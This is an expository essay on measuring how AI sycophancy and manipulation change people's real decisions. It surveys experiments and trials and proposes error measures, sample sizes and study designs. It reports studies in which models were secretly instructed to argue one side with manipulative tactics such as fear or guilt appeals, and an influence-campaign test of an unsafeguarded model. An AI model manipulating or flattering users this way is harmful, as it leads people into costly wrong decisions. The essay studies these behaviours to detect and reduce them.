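Google DeepMind has directly compared what a model writes with what people do afterwards, though for manipulation rather than sycophancy. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and food supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100, learned more about it, and rated it again.

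Two groups chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. With one group, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and with the other, not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. A third group read cards that favoured one side. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition, donating part of a bonus to a campaign, or staking a bonus on their investment plan. They learned only at the end that the campaigns and investments were fictitious.

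In the policy chats, an AI grader found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet people in the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they strengthened their views, changed sides, signed the petition or donated. Both groups were more likely than the card readers to change their views and sign, but not to donate. A developer that counted only manipulative tactics would have expected the two groups' views and actions to differ much more than they did.

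The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the effects were equal, and the researchers counted tactics only in the policy chats. Manipulative instructions did make some difference on the other topics, leading more people to strengthen their existing views about investments and more to switch sides on supplements.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their beliefs in chats where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in chats where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. No tactic was significantly correlated with what people did. The belief results are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

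The results varied so much by topic that Google DeepMind (2026) concluded that success in one domain does not predict success in another. The results also varied by country. On policy and supplements, Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen their views but more likely to commit themselves to action or give up money. The researchers pooled the groups for this comparison, so Indian participants may have been more willing to sign and donate whatever the AI wrote. Even so, the difference is a reason not to use changes in belief as a stand-in for actions.

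A sycophantic model follows the user's view instead of pushing a hidden goal as a manipulative one does, so the closest match to sycophancy in these experiments is the people who already agreed with the side the AI argued for. On investments, the AI strengthened these people's views more often than the cards did. On supplements, the AI without manipulative instructions did so less often than the cards. The cards were one-sided too, so every group received advice.

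Simulated users were a problem here too, because the model used manipulative tactics more often with them than with real participants. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns. The model scored in a range that the company associates with harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

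### The case for grading answers

Answer-content tests are still the easiest way to compare many models. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 messages to each of 102 models, which takes as few as 6,120 replies. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses from people for each model, so their design would need 61,200 responses to cover 102 models. A developer can also repeat the same messages after every change in training, and can test advice on an overdose or a violent partner without exposing anyone to a bad answer.

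The low cost of these tests is a weaker reason to skip trials with people before a major release. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, a senior author of the medical trial, argues that AI systems need testing with real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials. His team paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, and collected the data in under eight weeks. Staff and software cost more, but OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year. It could have afforded a trial before each one, though this could have delayed each release by weeks.

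There is some evidence that scores track effects on people. The chatbot with the more sycophantic answers left people's choices further apart in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, and left students with worse programs in the debugging experiment. But each experiment compared only two chatbots, one of them deliberately made unusually agreeable, so they can't show whether cutting an ordinary model's score by a few points would prevent any wrong acts.

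How well a test predicts decisions probably also depends on what it counts. Conlon and Schwardmann counted the arguments for and against each choice, while Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics and found no clear link between them and behaviour. Since one-sided facts and examples seem to mislead people more than praise does, a test that checks for missing objections is more likely to predict decisions than one that counts compliments. In the saver's case, such a test would check whether the chatbot mentioned the risk of needing the money in two years, regardless of whether the chatbot also called the plan bold.

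## How to measure the errors people make after taking advice

The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann is a good starting point for measuring the errors an AI causes, because it included a no-advice control. A study of errors also needs decisions that can be wrong, participants who give a complete first answer rather than just a leaning, and a version of the AI that agrees less than the ordinary one.

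### The steps of the evaluation

Researchers first choose decisions that have a known right answer, such as whether certain symptoms need emergency care, or a cost that experts have agreed on. The saver's case could become a written scenario in which someone has £25,000, needs £22,000 of it in two years and is thinking of putting £20,000 into one company's shares. The researchers should fix the answers and costs before the study begins. As in a balanced content test, they should also include decisions that most people get right at first.

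Each participant then decides alone and rates their confidence from 0 to 100. Stating a first decision may make people stick to it, as the radiologists did in the study by Fogliato and colleagues. The researchers can test for this by skipping the first decision for a random subset and comparing their final error rate with everyone else's.

Next, the researchers randomly assign participants to no advice, the ordinary model or a less agreeable version. The no-advice group should spend as long reconsidering as the others spend chatting, so that everyone has time to rethink their answers. The less agreeable version should differ from the ordinary model only in how it responds to the user's views. If it also has extra information about the right answer, as in the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues, researchers can't tell which difference changed the results. Participants should write their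 own messages, as they would in ordinary use.

After the chat, the researchers record the person's final decision, their confidence in it and any further checking they do, such as opening a reference page or asking for a second opinion. Where possible, the researchers also record what the person does, such as how they invest a real bonus. Some weeks later, they ask what the person has done since and, if the person agrees, look at records.

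Researchers at MIT are running an experiment with some of these features. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, the experiment separately varies "numerical" sycophancy, which moves an answer towards the user's belief, and "verbal" sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. Its last stage will measure the quality of people's decisions. The experiment has no results yet, but it could help settle whether slanted answers do more damage than praise.

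### Measures of error

Two shares describe how people's decisions change:

k = initially wrong decisions that are still wrong at the end / all initially wrong decisions

q = initially right decisions that are wrong at the end / all initially right decisions

If a share w of decisions starts out wrong, the final error rate is

wk + (1 − w)q.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 decisions start out wrong. With the ordinary model, people keep 60% of the wrong decisions and abandon 5% of the right ones, which leaves 180 + 35 = 215 errors. With the less agreeable version, they keep 50% and abandon 8%, which leaves 150 + 56 = 206. People using the less agreeable version correct 30 more mistakes but also make 21 more new ones, so a researcher who reported only the share of wrong decisions kept would greatly overstate the improvement.

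On questions with more than two possible answers, someone can switch from one wrong answer to another. This counts towards k, but researchers should record it separately because the person gave up the original mistake.

To weight errors by how much harm they do, researchers add up the agreed harm scores of all wrong final decisions and divide by the total number of decisions. They then subtract the same average for the group that got no advice. The difference is the AI's effect, which is negative if people did less harm with the advice than without it.

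Existing measures of reliance cover only some of the errors people make after taking advice. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority voting of doctors improves appropriateness of AI reliance in pathology*, had 32 pathology professionals look for dividing cells in tumour images, first alone and later with an AI. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong switch to the right answer when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Combining the votes of three pathologists raised relative AI reliance by about 9% and relative self-reliance by about 31%. But both measures count only cases where the person and the AI disagree, so neither includes false confirmation.

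### Two models with the same score

Suppose 1,000 people start with a wrong plan. For 800 of them the mistake would cost £100, and for the other 200 it would cost £5,000. Models A and B each endorse 400 of the plans, so a test based only on the content of their answers gives them the same score. Model A endorses 380 of the £100 mistakes and 20 of the £5,000 ones, while model B endorses 240 and 160 respectively. With either model, people keep 80% of the plans it endorses and 40% of those it challenges. Without advice, they would keep 60%.

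| | No advice | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans endorsed | None | 400 | 400 |
| £100 mistakes kept (of 800) | 480 | 472 | 416 |
| £5,000 mistakes kept (of 200) | 120 | 88 | 144 |
| All mistakes kept | 600 | 560 | 560 |
| Total cost | £648,000 | £487,200 | £761,600 |

Both models reduce the number of mistakes by 40, but model A saves people £160,800 compared with no advice, while model B costs them an extra £113,600. A content test could detect this difference if its designers had labelled each plan with its cost, but it could not detect a difference in how users responded.

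### How many decisions the study needs

Only initially wrong decisions can reveal false confirmation, so a study needs many more decisions than it can use to measure it. To compare two shares, p₁ and p₂, the number of initially wrong decisions required in each group is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With the constant 7.85, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. To detect a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of wrong decisions that people keep, each group needs 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385, initially wrong decisions. If 30% of decisions start out wrong, that means about 1,280 decisions per group, or 3,850 across the three groups. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 5,100 decisions per group.

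These figures assume that every decision comes from a different person. If each person makes ten decisions, about three will start out wrong, and someone who is stubborn about one is probably stubborn about the others. If the correlation between these decisions is 0.1, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.2, to about 154 people, or 1,540 decisions, per group. Conlon and Schwardmann collected about 15,000 decisions, so a study of this size is easily feasible.

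Harder questions would allow a smaller study, because more people would start out wrong. If 60% did, each group would need about 640 decisions. The researchers could then calculate the final error rate with a more realistic value of w, although people may respond differently to advice on hard questions.

A study designed to measure what happens to people's initially wrong decisions may include too few initially right ones to show whether people abandon them. With 1,280 decisions per group, about 900 start out right, but detecting a rise from 5% to 8% in the share abandoned requires about 1,060 initially right decisions per group. A developer could therefore measure the benefit of a less agreeable model without detecting that it leads people to abandon more right decisions.

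### Four places to run it

The same measures can be used in four settings, which differ in cost, risk and how closely they resemble ordinary use.

| Setting | Cost | Realism | Ethical concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Low, mostly computing | Models playing people, who may behave differently | Nobody receives the advice, but a false pass could harm later users |
| Laboratory tasks with money at stake | Moderate, mainly payments to participants | Real people, but small stakes and short chats | Researchers can limit losses and correct bad advice afterwards |
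| Trials in real services | High, with staff and long follow-up | Real decisions and consequences | Bad advice can do lasting damage |
| Logs with follow-up questions | Low to moderate | Real decisions, but often no comparison group | Privacy, and any damage has already happened |

Simulated users, like the simulated patients in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, are useful for measuring these errors only if they make the same mistakes as people. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared simulated users with people from an earlier experiment who had seen the start of an AI's answer and chosen whether to use it or look the answer up. People used 83–90% of answers that began confidently and 6–15% of those that began hesitantly. One simulated user accepted hesitant answers 66–93% of the time, and another never accepted any answer.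 The most accurate one differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

Wang and Hu tested only older open models, but newer ones won't necessarily be more realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks and found that more capable models were not reliably more lifelike. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave all the relevant information early and rarely pushed back when the AI made a mistake. A simulated saver who behaved this way would mention the two-year deadline in the first message, which would make the chatbot look safer than it is with real savers.

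*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made AI agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

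Some evidence supports simulating users. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing, and gave its simulated users profiles of real people's backgrounds and message styles. The simulated users' ratings of AI assistants had a correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings. That may be enough to reject poor versions of a model before a study with people, but agreement on ratings is not evidence that simulated users would keep the same wrong decisions as people.

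### Usability tests of medical devices

Medical device makers already watch people make mistakes before a product goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described how in 2016 guidance. Participants in the final test must represent the device's real users, with at least 15 from each distinct group, such as nurses and patients. They use the finished design in realistic conditions and carry out every critical task, one where an error could cause serious harm. The current edition, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), dates from August. In May, FDA (2026) also announced final guidance on what information about users and their errors makers should submit.

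Several of the 2016 rules would suit tests of chatbots. Observers record whether a task succeeded instead of relying on the user's opinion, and the test has to catch errors that users don't notice. This matters for sycophancy, which most of the students in the debugging experiment failed to notice. Observers also record "close calls", in which someone makes a dangerous error but corrects it in time. For example, a saver might fill in an order for £20,000 of shares, then remember the house and cancel, and the chatbot would look harmless if observers recorded only the final decision.

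Under the guidance, a safer design is also preferable to a warning. If people still make serious errors and the maker responds with better instructions or more training, it has to provide test data showing that these work. By the same standard, a chatbot company that responded to bad decisions by adding "AI can make mistakes" to the screen would need test data showing that the warning works.

Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but not to measure how often they happen. If a fault leads 10% of users into an error, a group of 15 has a 79% chance of including at least one person who makes it. The chance falls to 14% if the fault affects 1% of users. A developer could therefore use these sessions to find a confusing reply before release, but would still need the larger study to estimate k and q.

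### Cancers that appeared after screening

Some errors show up only later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Its main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

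There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI met that standard, although the reduction was not statistically significant. Screening with AI also found a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%). In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

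A chatbot trial could use the same approach by stating beforehand how large an increase in harmful errors it would tolerate, and by following users long enough to find errors that nobody could see on the day they got the advice. For the saver, follow-up would last two years, until the deposit is due. The Swedish trial tested a whole screening process, because the AI also decided which mammograms two radiologists should read. A chatbot trial would likewise measure the combined effect of what the AI writes, what users tell it and what they do next.

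### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The closest example with a language model is AI Consult, which Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads clinicians' notes as they work and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice or red for a serious problem. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits in 15 clinics, randomly giving about half the clinicians access to the tool. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and some of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

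The improvement looked larger when language models, rather than physicians, graded the visits. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors, while physicians found 13% fewer. A developer that uses a model to grade people's decisions should therefore have human experts check a sample.

The tool also ran in "shadow mode" for clinicians without access, recording the alerts they would have seen. A chatbot study could isolate the effect of false confirmation in the same way, by sending the no-advice group's questions to the AI without showing anyone the replies. Researchers could then compare people whose wrong decisions the AI supported with people in the no-advice group whose wrong decisions it would have supported. This works best for the first reply, because later ones depend on how the user responds.

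At first, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer serious problems unresolved than those who couldn't. The gap widened after Penda began coaching them and showing them how they compared with colleagues. A trial of the software without the coaching might have found little benefit.

Fewer errors in clinical records did not lead to a detectable improvement in patients' health. In follow-up calls for the 2025 study, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients in 16 of Penda's clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that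 brought the patient back, emergency care and harm from missed diagnoses.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers allowed for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but this was not statistically significant. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585, so the raw rates are misleading if some clinics see sicker patients. A chatbot company could mostly avoid this problem by randomising individual users.

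The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, but not a much smaller benefit. Detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Experts rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly, so better decisions may have helped a few patients without producing a measurable difference.

The researchers also examined how clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts. Experts judged 918 of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed only 195 in full. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases, and at least 634 of those must have involved sound advice. Measuring only overreliance would have missed the more common problem in these clinics, failing to act on good advice.

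### Decisions without a right answer

Outsiders cannot judge many personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, as right or wrong. Researchers can still ask people before the chat what they want and what they would count as a bad result, then check the decision against those answers. Someone who says that keeping the house matters most, and then stakes the deposit on one company, has made an error by their own standard. Regret is a weaker measure, because people can regret a sensible gamble that failed and be satisfied with a foolish one that paid off.

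Parts of a personal decision may also have checkable answers. A researcher can check whether someone still remembers what a sister said in her own defence, but not whether they should forgive her. If an answer needs expert judgment, more than one expert should assess it independently. In the Kenyan trial, two physicians reviewed each reported event, and a third decided if they could not agree.

### The risk to participants

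Deliberately giving someone bad advice about a real illness or house deposit would be wrong. Researchers can study such decisions with written scenarios instead. In a real service, they can compare the ordinary model with a less agreeable one, so that nobody gets a model designed to be more sycophantic than the one they already use. The less agreeable model could still do harm, for example by discouraging someone from seeing a doctor, so researchers should test it in scenarios first.

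Agweyu and colleagues' trial is an example of oversight in a study with real consequences. Patients gave written consent, and the researchers excluded anyone who needed emergency care. An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. The researchers had to report deaths and other serious events to the board within 48 hours of learning of them.

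Informed consent is harder to get when knowing a study's purpose would change its result. If participants know that a study is about sycophancy, they will probably look for it. Researchers could tell them that the study compares styles of advice and that some of the advice may be wrong, then explain the details afterwards. That is reasonable for a decision with $3 at stake, but not for a medical one, because participants might act on wrong advice before they hear the explanation.

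### Models that change before the results arrive

The Kenyan trial used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o and enrolled its last patients in July 2025. *Nature Medicine* published the results on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Newer models were available by then, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one moment in time.

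A newer version can also improve on one measure but not another. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its mammography software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share barely changed, at 44.5% and 45.0%. Someone who looked only at the first result might overestimate how many missed cancers the new version would prevent.

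To check whether a long trial of an old model still applies to a new one, a developer could give both models the same set of laboratory decisions. If k, q and the average harm per error are similar, the old trial is still a reasonable guide to the new model. If they have changed much, the developer needs a new trial.

### Before release and afterwards

Before release, a developer could use content tests and simulated users to reject the worst versions, then watch small groups of people make critical decisions, and finally run the three-group study. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) used similar stages in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* to test software that predicts how lung cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. Physicians predicted outcomes for 100 past cases better with the tool, and the team is now testing it on more than 2,000 new patients.

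A study done before release can't rule out rare disasters. If none of 3,850 conversations leads to one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 3,850, or 0.08%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the 12 million weekly consultations in the earlier example would lead to more than 9,000 disasters a week. Short studies also can't show what happens after months of use, when people may trust the AI more or have learned to discount its praise.

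Monitoring after release can cover these gaps if the company keeps a comparison group. It could give the new model to a random half of users, leave the rest on the old one for a few weeks, and then ask both groups what they did and how it turned out. This would show whether the new model causes more harm than the old one, but not whether either is better than no AI.

Follow-up questions are only useful if enough people answer them. Penda's routine calls reached about 38% of patients in the 2025 study. In the later trial, staff called on days 3 and 14, kept trying people they hadn't reached, and lost touch with fewer than 1%. Low response rates can hide harm when the people who were harmed are less likely to answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users come to harm, and 20% of them answer the follow-up, compared with 40% of the others. The company then hears from 20 people who were harmed and 360 who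 weren't, and estimates the rate of harm at about 5% when the true rate is 10%.
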